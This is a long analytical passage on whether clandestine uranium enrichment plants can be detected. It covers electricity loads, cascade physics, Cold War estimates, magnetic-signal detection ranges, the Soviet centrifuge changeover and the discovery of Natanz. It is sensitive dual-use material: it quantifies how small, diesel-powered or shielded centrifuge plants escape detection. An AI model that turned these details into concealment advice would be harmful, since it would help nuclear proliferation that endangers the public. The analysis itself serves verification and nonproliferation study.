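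Centrifuge plants barely show in electricity use partly because a modern one uses about a fiftieth as much electricity per SWU as a gaseous diffusion plant. It matters just as much that they can be small. Even a diffusion plant, at the usual efficiency, would draw an average of only 1.4 MW to make 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, far too little to notice in the Soviet regional figures. The diffusion plants that the United States, the Soviet Union and China built for their weapons drew from about 70 to more than 1,000 times as much.

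### Why diffusion plants had to be large

A diffusion stage can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%, however little gas passes through it. In an efficient cascade, each stage raises the ratio by only about half that much over the stage below, because the other half of the separation depletes the gas that returns down the cascade. Going from tails of 0.32% uranium-235 to a product of 90% therefore takes about 3,700 perfect stages, close to the 4,000 that American analysts thought weapons-grade uranium required. A plant that makes 25 kg a year needs as many stages as one that makes 25 tonnes.

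An average load of 1.4 MW spread over 3,700 stages comes to about 370 watts each, roughly what a kitchen blender uses. Most of the stages would get even less, because the ones near the feed point do most of the pumping. The upward flow of uranium at any point in an ideal cascade is:

flow = 2 × P × (e_P − e) / [0.0043 × e × (1 − e)]

Here P is the amount of product, e_P its enrichment and e the enrichment at that point. To make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, the stages near the feed point would pump about 170 kg of uranium an hour, and those where the gas had reached 80% would pump less than 1 kg an hour. Nearly half of the stages work on uranium already above 20%. In a single cascade like this one, those stages do only about 3% of the separative work, so they would run on about 25 watts each on average.

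An engineer would therefore have to build well over a thousand tiny compressors, each sealed tightly enough to hold a corrosive gas. Small compressors also tend to waste a larger share of their power than big ones. It would be easier to install oversized machines and accept the wasted electricity. Something like this may explain why Lanzhou made so little enriched uranium relative to its power supply in 1964 and 1965.

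The American and Soviet plants were also large because their governments wanted thousands of bombs. A country that has to build thousands of stages anyway can raise its output a lot by making them bigger. The power supply then affects the choice of site. According to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 2005), wartime planners put their diffusion plant in Tennessee partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority had plenty of coal and hydroelectric power.

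With the separation factors that Glaser calculated for an early Pakistani centrifuge, an ideal cascade would need only about 40 to 70 stages to cover the same range. The size of the plant then depends on how many machines the operator runs in parallel in each stage. A plant with a thousand machines can use the same centrifuge model as one with fifty thousand, at much the same efficiency.

### The Union Carbide study of 1960

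The US government knew about this problem early. In February 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission, seeking background for disarmament talks, asked Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, how a country without nuclear weapons might use centrifuges to make a few. The answer, *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Batch and Von Halle, 1960), came eleven days after the Commission's first letter, and the company warned that it had not had time for a thorough investigation.

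They considered a plant making 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb, and worked out the details for two kinds of centrifuge. One was a German machine developed under Wilhelm Groth at the University of Bonn. The other was an improved version of a simpler machine by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union and was then at the University of Virginia.

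| | German machine | Improved Zippe machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status in 1960 | Prototype available | Needed three years of development |
| Wall speed | 300 metres per second | 450 metres per second |
| Output of one machine | 3.6 SWU a year | 7.2 SWU a year |
| Machines in the plant | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Load given in the text | about 3 MW | about 1 MW |
| Load used for the cost estimates | 2.4 MW | 1.2 MW |
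| Ground area | about half an acre | about a quarter of an acre |

Both plants have a capacity of 8,640 SWU a year. Dividing a year's electricity by that figure gives 2,400 to 3,000 kWh per SWU for the German machines and 1,000 to 1,200 for the improved Zippe machines. The plant with German machines would have used as much electricity per SWU as gaseous diffusion. It would have been easier to hide than a diffusion plant only because it could be built that small.

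Levin and colleagues do not explain where the power went. Their drawing of the German machine shows oil bearings, a cooling jacket around the motor and a cooling coil in the casing, which suggests that friction wasted a lot of the power. The plant also needed vacuum pumps, refrigeration and cooling water.

At the assumed price, electricity made up less than 2% of the annual operating cost with the German machines and about 3% with the improved Zippe machines, compared with the roughly 85% that the Congressional Budget Office paper gave for diffusion. A government that wanted one or two bombs a year therefore had no strong financial reason to choose the more efficient machine.

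For hiding the plant, however, they treated the low power requirement as the most important feature of the centrifuge process. Ordinary power lines could easily supply the plant. So could diesel generators on the site, and then nobody could find the plant by studying utility records or the power grid. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre of fuel per kWh, so a 3 MW plant would need about 18,000 litres a day. Outsiders would instead have to notice the fuel deliveries, about one tanker lorry every other day.

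The study sorted countries into three groups by industrial strength, with West Germany and Sweden in the strongest, Brazil and Israel in the middle, and Egypt and Cuba in the weakest. In a typical country in the weakest group, the 3 MW plant would use 2 to 5% of all electricity, which implies national consumption of only about 0.5 to 1.3 billion kWh a year. Even there, the plant's share is no larger than the 5% error that the power balance example for the Urals assumed for generation alone. A local power engineer would be more likely than a foreign economist to notice the plant.

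### How far the early estimates could be trusted

Levin and colleagues estimated the performance of plants that did not exist. They wrote that they had no indication that anyone had successfully run even two connected centrifuges. They also assumed that both machines would reach 60% of their theoretical capacity, although Zippe's machine had reached only about 20 to 30%.

The P-2, the Pakistani centrifuge of German design, gives a rough check on the improved Zippe machine because it is a similar length and spins slightly faster. According to Habib, a centrifuge's capacity rises in proportion to its length and to the square of its wall speed. Scaling up the 1960 figure this way gives about 8 SWU a year for a P-2, but the usual estimate is 5. A plant of 1,200 such machines would have fallen well short of 50 kg. The power estimate, by contrast, was too pessimistic. Levin and colleagues allowed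 0.8 to 1 kW per machine, while the usual figure for a P-2 is 200 watts, although their figure also covered the supporting equipment.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960) gives an estimate from another contractor, General Electric, for a plant that would make 500 kg a year on about 1 MW. With Union Carbide's allowance of 173 SWU per kilogram, that is about 100 kWh per SWU, ten to thirty times less than Union Carbide's figures implied. An analyst who had found a 1 MW centrifuge plant in 1960 could not have told from these studies whether it made 17 kg a year or 500.

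General Electric's estimate of energy intensity turned out to be closer, since modern plants match or improve on it. The staff added that some 20 to 30 countries had the skills to design and build such a plant, apart from preparing the feed material. They recommended seeking agreements with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to control centrifuge information and equipment.

Union Carbide then revised its work. In *Nth Power Evaluation*, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) compared six centrifuge models and estimated a load of 0.5 to 8.4 MW for a plant making 50 kg a year and 2.9 to 21 MW for one making 500 kg. They included Zippe's original machine only for comparison and did not think it feasible even for the smaller plant, so the highest estimates may describe a plant that nobody would build. The larger plant needed much less than ten times the power of the smaller one, perhaps because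 some supporting equipment draws about the same power in both.

### How much comes from size and how much from efficiency

Habib's model plant for a secret programme has 1,000 P-2 centrifuges. It could make 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% a year, using about 200 kW and about 500 square metres of space. Newer machines would need less room. By the capacities he lists, about 120 TC-12 machines from the European company Urenco, or 16 of the 12-metre American model, could do the same work.

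The table sets this plant beside the others.

| Plant | 90% uranium a year | Steady load | kWh per SWU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion plant with a 100 MW supply, at the usual efficiency | about 1,840 kg | 100 MW | 2,500 |
| Imaginary small diffusion plant | 25 kg | 1.4 MW | 2,500 |
| German machines, 1960 study | 50 kg | 2.4–3 MW | 2,400–3,000 |
| Improved Zippe machines, 1960 study | 50 kg | 1–1.2 MW | 1,000–1,200 |
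| General Electric's design, 1960 | 500 kg | about 1 MW | about 100 |
| 1,000 P-2 machines | 25 kg | 0.2 MW | about 350 |
| Modern centrifuges | 25 kg | 0.027 MW | 50 |

The imaginary small diffusion plant draws about 70 times less power than a 100 MW one, with no gain in efficiency. Replacing it with P-2 centrifuges cuts the load by another factor of 7. For a country with early centrifuges, then, being able to build a small plant reduces the load much more than the lower energy intensity does. With modern machines the efficiency factor rises to about 50, so size and efficiency contribute about equally.

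The load falls further if the plant starts from partly enriched uranium. Habib calculates that a plant fed with uranium enriched to 4.4% would need 300 P-2 machines instead of 1,000, which implies a load of about 60 kW. In 2004 NPEC, a Washington policy group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons, estimated a larger saving of about four-fifths of the enrichment effort, which would leave a load of about 40 kW.

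Large commercial centrifuge plants are in known locations, but their electricity use doesn't show what they are making. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, considered a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year. At 50 kWh per SWU, it would draw about 23 MW. They calculated that if its operators reconfigured one-eighth of the plant, it could make 17 of the IAEA's benchmark quantities of weapons-usable uranium each month. A centrifuge uses about the same power at any enrichment, so the plant's electricity use would change little, if at all.

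### The same loads in ordinary buildings

An average American home uses a little over 10,000 kWh a year, or a steady 1.2 kW. The modern centrifuge plant in the table would use about as much electricity as 22 homes, and the P-2 plant about as much as 170 homes or roughly one large supermarket. The 3 MW plant of 1960 would use about as much as 2,500 homes or a big hospital. Only the diffusion plant, at 100 MW, uses electricity on the scale of heavy industry such as aluminium smelting.

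These loads are much smaller than the errors in the CIA's methods in the Urals. Reeves's estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk had a margin of error of 150 MW either way, enough to power 750 of the P-2 plants. In the worked example of a regional power balance, the uncertainty in the remainder was about 3.5 billion kWh a year, about 2,000 times what one P-2 plant uses. Reeves also worked from a board that generally included only lines of 110 kV and above. An ordinary local line can carry 3 MW, so the plant would not have appeared on the board.

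Someone with the meter readings for every building in a country might have a better chance of finding a plant. Centrifuges run day and night for years, so their load hardly varies, whereas shops and workshops use much less power at night. But cold stores, pumping stations and telephone exchanges also run around the clock, so a search for steady 200 kW loads would find many other sites. It would also miss a plant that runs on its own generators.

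The heat is no easier to detect. Nearly all of the 200 kW becomes heat in the building, or about 400 watts per square metre of floor, compared with 2,600 to 6,000 at the Portsmouth diffusion plant. By Zhang and von Hippel's condition, a 500-square-metre roof would have to be about 3°C warmer than its surroundings for the ASTER satellite sensor to detect it, and 14 to 28°C warmer for Landsat-5. The roof of a poorly insulated workshop could easily pass the lower threshold in winter, so a detection would tell an analyst little. Bernstein concluded that satellite heat images could not serve as a check on their own even for very large enrichment plants, partly because operators could take countermeasures. He thought the images were useful mainly for prompting an inspection or reducing how often inspectors had to visit.

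### Kemp's argument and the replies to it

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former science adviser at the US State Department, built a broader case on these properties. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He added that centrifuges make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect. He reasoned that if both claims are right, policies that rely on controlling technology will fail, and governments should concentrate on why countries want nuclear weapons.

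In the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Milan (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of diffusion and centrifuge plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and had about 12,000 workers at its peak. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp wrote, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would supply one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. He put the price in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

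The figures for P-2 machines agree with this. A generator of about 200 kW is an ordinary commercial product and would burn about 1,200 litres of diesel a day. The Union Carbide studies from the 1960s partly support this, since the 1964 range of 0.5 to 8.4 MW covers plants that would have needed one generator and others that would have needed several.

In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp said that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technical barrier to building centrifuges had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. But he also said that a state has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had failed because they did not.

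The replies mostly accept Kemp's point about detection. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, agreed in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that governments rely too much on restricting supplies and that a small secret plant runs little risk of remote detection. Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) wrote in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that the weak physical signs of centrifuge plants limit remote sensing, and that the IAEA's task is hard in any case because it has to show that something does not exist.

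Kemp was slightly more hopeful about detection in a later review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016). He found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting traces of secret nuclear work in the environment, which he attributed to high costs, the limits of the detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how strong the traces would be. But he thought research could improve the prospects.

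Two years later, in MIT News' *Explained*, he proposed looking for a specific trace. When uranium hexafluoride escapes, it reacts with water vapour in the air and forms uranyl fluoride, a dust that comes only from uranium processing. He wanted to detect it with cheap sensors around a country and use weather data to trace it back to a few buildings. The sensors did not exist, and leaks are rare. Habib points out that the gas inside a centrifuge plant is below atmospheric pressure, so a crack in a pipe lets air in and lets little gas out.

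A secret plant also needs people, uranium and time. Kemp said in the same interview that traditional intelligence has some chance of finding a programme because enrichment takes many people, though he thought it unreliable in closed societies. Levin and his co-authors wrote in 1964 that adequate inspection would probably prevent secret operation in a country with no uranium ore of its own. The 1960 design needed about 25 tons of uranium a year, which the study called a small amount to divert in a country with a nuclear power programme. Building the plant and producing a first weapon would take about five years in the most industrial countries and eight in the least, which gives informants and defectors plenty of time to expose it.

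So Kemp's case is strong for remote sensing and weaker for detection in general. It is strongest for electricity use, because a plant powered by the single diesel generator he describes would draw nothing from the grid.

### Magnetic fields from the motors

An analyst who can't measure a plant's load might still detect another electrical sign of it. *Uranium Signatures*, a reference page on GlobalSecurity.org, suggests that even a very small centrifuge plant might emit sound or radio noise detectable at close range. Habib calculated how close an instrument would have to be to detect the motors' magnetic fields.

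Each centrifuge has an electric motor whose coils carry alternating current, and the current produces a magnetic field that reverses many times a second. A P-2 rotor turns about 1,000 times a second. Habib assumed a motor with eight magnetic poles for each phase of its supply, which means that the current has to alternate four times as fast as the rotor turns:

supply frequency = rotations per second × poles / 2 = 1,000 × 8 / 2 = 4,000 Hz

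The motors' signal has a different frequency from mains electricity, which alternates at 50 or 60 Hz, so a receiver can pick it out, but the signal fades quickly with distance. Within a few kilometres, the field of a small coil falls with the cube of the distance, so it is eight times weaker at twice the distance. Habib measured the field of a computer's fan motor from 2 to 28 cm away and found that it fell with the distance to the power 2.9, close to the predicted 3. The data also implied that the motor had about 600 turns of wire, and he counted between 550 and 650 when he took it apart.

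He then applied the model to a plant of 1,000 P-2 machines. The motors do not alternate in step, so their fields partly cancel, and the total field grows only with the square root of the number of motors. A thousand motors produce about 32 times the field of one, and ten thousand produce about 100 times as much. For an unshielded plant, he calculated a field of about 12 trillionths of a tesla at 100 metres. At 2 kilometres it was 1.6 femtotesla (0.0016 trillionths of a tesla), about thirty billion times weaker than the Earth's field.

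A sensitive receiver tuned to 4,000 Hz can filter out the Earth's steady field, but it still picks up radio pulses from lightning, which travel thousands of kilometres. Using noise measurements from California and Colorado, Habib estimated that a filter that clips these pulses would leave 0.65 to 6.5 femtotesla of noise. For detection, he required a signal twice as strong as that noise. The table gives the resulting detection distances.

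| Centrifuges | No casing | 10 mm aluminium casing | 50 mm aluminium casing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 650 m to 1.4 km | 40–100 m | under 10 m |
| 1,000 | 1–2.1 km | 70–150 m | under 10 m |
| 10,000 | 1.4–3.1 km | 100–220 m | under 10 m |

He put the detection range without a casing at 0.5 to 3 km. Using a hundred times as many machines only about doubles that distance, because the signal grows with the square root of the number of machines but falls with the cube of the distance.

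The casing matters most. Every 1.25 mm of aluminium reduces a 4,000 Hz magnetic field to a little over a third of its strength, so 10 mm reduces it by a factor of about 3,000. The casings of real machines may be thicker. Habib cites press reports of North Korean orders for aluminium tubes with walls 52 mm thick, which a Western official said fitted the specifications for centrifuge casings. If the motors sit inside tubes like that, the signal disappears before it leaves the building. Soil makes much less difference, because a plant would have to be tens of metres underground for the soil to weaken the field much.

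Even the distances without a casing are optimistic for many sites, because Habib counted only natural noise, and factories and cities add more. He also considered the electric field, which was detectable over a shorter distance, about 200 to 600 metres for 1,000 unshielded machines.

At these ranges the method could help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but it could not be used to search a country. A receiver with a range of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres. Covering a country of 500,000 square kilometres, about the size of Spain, would take at least 160,000 receivers, or about 7 million with a 10 mm casing and a range of 150 metres.

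### A test on the power line

The motors might also be detectable by measuring the power line outside the plant. Centrifuge plants use frequency converters to turn mains current into the much higher-frequency current the motors need. Some of the converters' output could leak back into the mains, where it might appear as a small signal at the motors' frequency.

Habib tried this with one small converter and a motor of seven-eighths of a horsepower, which uses about as much power as three P-2 machines. He ran the motor at 400 Hz and connected an oscilloscope to the same line about two feet away. He found no distinct signal at 400 Hz, but the noise on the line rose across all the frequencies he examined and roughly doubled between 250 and 300 Hz.

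The test was too limited to settle the question. His instrument took 1,000 samples a second, so it could not register anything above 500 Hz, and he calculated that a real P-2 motor would run at about 4,000 Hz. A plant with a thousand machines would also use different and much larger converters. Even if the rise in general noise carries over to a real plant, it is a poor clue, because the same kind of converter drives lifts, pumps and air conditioners, and an instrument on the street would have to distinguish a centrifuge plant from all of them.

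## The Soviet change to centrifuges that US intelligence missed

In July 1964 the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was probably not making much enriched uranium with centrifuges. By then centrifuges had been running for about seven years at Verkh-Neyvinsk (now Novouralsk), the plant whose power supply Reeves had deduced. Over the next three decades centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion there and at the three other Soviet enrichment plants. Electricity use fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, while enrichment capacity at least doubled.

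### A pilot plant in an old diffusion building

Soviet centrifuge research began in the mid-1930s under Fritz Lange, who had fled Hitler's Germany. According to *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin 2004), the breakthrough came early in 1952. A long, thin rotor bends and shakes at certain speeds, called its resonances, and can break as it passes through them. Soviet designers avoided this with a rotor so short that it reaches its working speed before the first resonance. The rotor spins on a thin needle, with a magnetic bearing at the top. A short rotor does less separative work than a long one, but Soviet planners thought their factories were best suited to making simple, reliable machines in huge numbers.

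In October 1955 the Soviet government ordered a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges at Novouralsk to test their reliability and performance. The plant started up in 1957. Podvig places it in the building that had held the site's first diffusion plant and puts its capacity at 1,500 SWU a year, enough for about 8 kg of 90% enriched uranium. Even if it used 3,000 kWh per SWU, as much as the least efficient design in the Union Carbide study of 1960, it would have drawn only about half a megawatt. The whole site drew hundreds of megawatts, so nobody could have found the pilot plant by studying the power lines.

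On 22 August 1960, six months after the Union Carbide study, the Soviet government ordered a large centrifuge plant at Novouralsk. The site had already installed a first industrial centrifuge unit in one of its working diffusion buildings.

Bukharin says the large plant started up in three phases between 1962 and 1964, while Podvig dates the phases to 1964–66. They may be dating different events, such as first operation and full capacity. Podvig estimates that the plant added 40% to the site's capacity, or about 0.72 million SWU a year, enough to produce about 3,800 kg of weapons-grade uranium annually. A Russian report that the plant held 700,000 centrifuges fits this estimate, since each machine of that type probably produced about 1 SWU a year. Workers stacked the centrifuges in several layers.

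### Four plants change over

Novouralsk shut down three of its four remaining diffusion plants in 1966 and 1967 and began replacing them with centrifuges. Two of the refilled buildings had once held diffusion plants with a combined capacity of about 0.11 million SWU a year, and with centrifuges they reached more than 2 million. By 1971 the site had 4.88 million SWU a year of centrifuge capacity and 1.3 million of diffusion capacity. It began dismantling the last diffusion plant in 1973.

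At Zelenogorsk in Siberia, diffusion and centrifuge capacity grew at the same time. The first centrifuges began running in June 1964, in a building that the plant officially called the "chemical purification plant". The three diffusion buildings did not reach full capacity until 1970. Angarsk was the last plant to switch to centrifuges, apparently because it lies in an earthquake zone and Soviet engineers did not have a centrifuge that could withstand the shaking until the late 1980s.

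The table gives Podvig's estimates in millions of SWU a year.

| Site | Diffusion at its height | First centrifuges | End of diffusion | Capacity in 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novouralsk | 1.8 (1962) | 1957 | Dismantling of the last plant began in 1973 | 11.9 |
| Zelenogorsk | 1.95 (1970) | 1964 | 1990 | 7.0 |
| Seversk (Tomsk) | 1.3 (1961) | Conversion began in 1973 | By 1993 | 3.4 |
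| Angarsk | 2.6 (1970) | 1990 | By 1993 | 2.0 |

Bukharin cites Russian specialists who wrote that the change cut electricity use by a factor of ten while capacity rose two to three times. Electricity use per SWU therefore fell by a factor of 20 to 30. If diffusion used the usual 2,500 kWh per SWU, the centrifuges used 83 to 125 kWh, which is plausible for machines of the 1970s and 1980s.

The saving in megawatts is harder to estimate because neither Bukharin nor Podvig gives each plant's load. The diffusion capacity still running around 1970 was about 7.15 million SWU a year. At 2,500 kWh per SWU it would have drawn about 2,000 MW, so a tenfold cut would have saved around 1,800 MW. If the older machines were as inefficient as the 1950s figures for Verkh-Neyvinsk suggest, the saving was larger.

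### The estimates of 1964 and 1969

In July 1964, US intelligence agencies judged that significant production by centrifuges or other methods was unlikely, given "the present size of the Soviet gaseous diffusion complex" (CIA, *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2-64)*). Bukharin quotes the passage in his history of Cold War atomic intelligence.

This assumption was somewhat reasonable. Diffusion plants are expensive, and a government that already had several might see no need for a second process. The agencies had also seen the Soviets expand diffusion for years, with new plants at Angarsk and Zelenogorsk.

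A large plant takes years to build, so the diffusion complex of 1964 reflected choices the Soviets had made in the 1950s. In 1964, less than four years had passed since they ordered the large centrifuge plant. The size of the diffusion complex was also a reason to expect centrifuges, because electricity was the main cost of diffusion, and a country that ran a great deal of diffusion had the most to gain from a process that used far less power.

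The mistake at first made little difference to estimates of the Soviet uranium stock, because centrifuges had done very little of the separative work by mid-1966. But an analyst who counted only diffusion through the end of 1987 would have missed about 280 million SWU, according to Podvig's figures.

*Soviet Nuclear Program*, an online archive's one-line summary of a top-secret US document from September 1969, mentions Soviet experiments with the gas centrifuge and calls this speculative. The summary is weak evidence of what US agencies believed. But if it is accurate, they were still speculating about experiments when the Novouralsk plant had been using centrifuges on an industrial scale for at least three years and was already replacing its diffusion machines.

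### One load, two processes

According to Bukharin, US intelligence agencies in 1965 considered their estimates of the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants reasonably accurate, but said the plants' efficiency, and therefore their output, was very uncertain. They estimated the power from overhead photographs and analysis of the electricity grid, neither of which could show how the power was divided within a plant.

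That division matters a great deal. Suppose a site uses a fraction s of its electricity for centrifuges at 100 kWh per SWU and the rest for diffusion at 2,500. Compared with a site that uses the same electricity for diffusion alone, its output is multiplied by:

(1 − s) + 25 × s = 1 + 24 × s

Moving about 4% of a diffusion plant's electricity to centrifuges doubles its output. Moving 15%, the margin of error in Reeves's estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk, raises output 4.6 times. The first Soviet centrifuges were probably less efficient than these figures assume. If they used 350 kWh per SWU, like the early Pakistani P-2, moving 4% of the electricity would raise output by only about a quarter.

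Analysts would also have had no output figure to compare with the electrical load. Debris from nuclear tests showed what the bombs contained, but not how much uranium the Soviets had stockpiled. If analysts had learned that Novouralsk was producing more than expected, better diffusion machines would have seemed an adequate explanation, because the agencies knew they were unsure how efficient the Soviet machines were.

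The next table estimates Novouralsk's electricity loads from Podvig's capacity figures and the usual electricity use per SWU. The estimates use 2,500 kWh per SWU for diffusion, 350 for the centrifuges of 1966 and 100 for later ones, and are based on the assumption that all the diffusion machines were gone by 1979. The real loads in the 1960s may have been higher, but the direction of change would be the same.

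| Year | Actual capacity (million SWU a year) | Share from centrifuges | Steady load | Capacity inferred from the load, assuming diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 1.8 | Close to none | about 510 MW | 1.8 |
| 1966 | 2.5 | 29% | about 540 MW | 1.9 |
| 1971 | 6.2 | 79% | about 430 MW | 1.5 |
| 1979 | 9.5 | 100% | about 110 MW | 0.4 |

In 1966 the new centrifuges would have added only about 29 MW to the load, well within the 150 MW margin of Reeves's estimate. An analyst who noticed the increase and attributed it to diffusion would have estimated the added capacity at 0.1 million SWU a year, a seventh of the true figure. From 1966 to 1971 capacity rose about two and a half times while the load fell by a fifth. Judged by its load in 1979, Novouralsk would have seemed to have almost stopped enriching uranium, when it was doing more than five times as much separative work as in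 1962.

Photographs would have supported the wrong reading, because the Soviets put many of the new machines in the old halls. Zhang and von Hippel proposed using satellites to measure heat from the roofs of a diffusion plant to check that it had closed, but this method would have shown only that a converted building was cooler than before. The agencies also had an innocent explanation for a falling electrical load, since Bukharin writes that Soviet demand for new weapons uranium began to decline in the mid-1960s.

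The four sites also worked as one system. Angarsk made only low-enriched uranium, which the other plants presumably used as feed for weapons-grade material. Most of the separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium is done at low enrichment, so some of the work behind each kilogram from Novouralsk or Seversk could have used Angarsk's electricity. Even an analyst who knew the enrichment process would have needed to add up the electricity use of all four plants to estimate their total output.

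### What the Soviets hid

By 1965 US intelligence agencies had correctly identified every Soviet site that made weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. In Bukharin's view, the Soviet secrecy system failed to hide those large sites but very effectively hid what went on inside the buildings. Soldiers who helped build nuclear sites signed a 25-year non-disclosure agreement. The plants communicated with Moscow mostly by teletype and telephone over landlines and microwave links, which were harder to intercept than short-wave radio, and couriers carried the most sensitive documents.

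The large factories needed to make 700,000 centrifuges could have been another clue. Bukharin's survey of the Russian industry lists centrifuge manufacturers in Vladimir, Kovrov and Nizhny Novgorod, ordinary cities far from the enrichment plants. He does not say when each began production. A factory that makes thin metal tubes and small motors has no cooling towers, reactors or special power supply that would identify it as nuclear, and Bukharin thinks the CIA tended to miss sites without such features.

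The biggest risk to the secret came from the foreign scientists who had worked on the centrifuges. Soviet forces had taken Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe prisoner during the war, and both did centrifuge research in the Soviet Union. The authorities kept German and Austrian scientists away from weapons work as far as they could and made them wait two years before going home, so that their knowledge would be out of date. Zippe returned to the West and patented the short centrifuge there.

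Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, called the patent plagiarism of a Soviet invention. In his 1991 book, as quoted by Bukharin, Sinev says that Soviet officials learned of the patent and decided to say nothing, so that the West would keep believing they relied on diffusion. A protest would have shown that they still cared about the centrifuge. Another participant complained that secrecy had kept the Soviet Union from patenting its own design abroad, which had cost it money and hurt morale.

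Sinev had a stake in the argument over who invented what. Burr (2015) writes in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that Zippe and Steenbeck began to solve the problems that had defeated the American wartime project. Bukharin credits the 1952 concept to "Russian experts". Both accounts may be partly right, since Steenbeck led a mixed German and Soviet group.

Silence about the patent did not hide the research, because Zippe had caught the attention of US intelligence and later rebuilt his machine at the University of Virginia. American officials therefore had a working knowledge of the Soviet design by 1960, but they took it mainly as a warning about other countries. Burr reports that in 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission believed West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge programme in the world, although the Soviet pilot plant had been running for three years.

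American secrecy may have made the intelligence failure worse. In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify centrifuge research. An Atomic Energy Commission task force found that by late 1966 only 495 Americans had ever held clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. The agencies therefore had few experts who knew enough about modern centrifuges to question the 1964 judgement. Burr does not draw this connection, and it is hard to test.

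### When the West found out

Bukharin gives no date for the discovery. His intelligence history ends in 1970, so it does not show whether classified estimates in the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than the one from 1964. He does report Sinev's claim that the industrial use of centrifuges stayed hidden for more than 30 years. That would roughly place the discovery in the late 1980s at the earliest, counting from the start of the pilot plant in 1957, or in the early 1990s, counting from the order for the large plant in 1960.

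If Sinev is right, trade with the West did not reveal the change to centrifuges. The Soviet government offered to enrich uranium for foreign customers in 1968, partly because the centrifuges were giving it spare capacity. It signed a contract with France in 1971, and Novouralsk made the first delivery in 1973. A customer who receives a cylinder of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride can't easily tell which process produced it. The offer suggested that the Soviets had spare capacity, but lower military demand could also explain that.

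By the early 1990s the programme was public. Sinev's book came out in Moscow in 1991. In December 1992 Russia agreed to build a centrifuge enrichment plant in China, and its nuclear ministry began selling the technology that its Soviet predecessor had hidden its use of. The *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, a long-running research series on nuclear arsenals, dates much of the new information on the closed cities to the years after the Soviet Union broke up. Bukharin took his dates largely from later Russian industry publications, including a 1999 article in the Novouralsk plant's newsletter.

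In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, and under that agreement the two countries began visiting each other's plants the same year. In 1996 American monitors opened a permanent office in Novouralsk, where the Russians were diluting the weapons uranium into reactor fuel.

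## How Natanz and Fordow were found, and what their power equipment showed

American analysts knew where the Soviet enrichment plants were but not what was running inside them. Iran's two secret centrifuge plants first had to be found. An Iranian exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, and the United States, Britain and France announced the existence of Fordow in September 2009. Iran was still building both plants then, so neither was using electricity for enrichment, and according to published accounts, electricity played no part in either discovery. Power equipment became useful evidence once analysts knew where the plants were.

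### Natanz in 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. According to NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012), the group's spokesman Alireza Jafarzadeh described two "top secret" sites, at Natanz and Arak, and the front companies buying equipment for them. The group was right about Natanz's location but described its purpose only vaguely, as producing nuclear fuel, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006).

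Outsiders then looked for the site in satellite images. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group founded by a former UN inspector, had only the NCRI's crude directions. Its report *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* explains that it found a picture of Natanz in a commercial imaging company's archive, dated 16 September 2002, a month after the press conference. In December, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) published *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, which used satellite images and confidential sources to conclude that one site was for enriched uranium and another was for heavy water, which some reactors use. The images alone may therefore not have been enough to identify the process.

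The IAEA was already asking to visit Natanz. Iran acknowledged the plant, and inspectors first went there in February 2003. The IAEA described the centrifuges as sophisticated and the result of a large, expensive effort.

There are three accounts of who knew about Natanz before August 2002:

- In December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs reported that US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based partly on high-resolution images and on information about Iran's purchases. By his account, the United States told the IAEA where the plant was and what it was for before the NCRI spoke.
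- John Negroponte, a former US Director of National Intelligence, told the broadcaster PBS that opponents of the regime inside Iran had revealed the enrichment work. Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected to this, citing Hibbs and pointing out that Negroponte had not taken up that post until 2005.
- The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* has a third version, a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the exile group.

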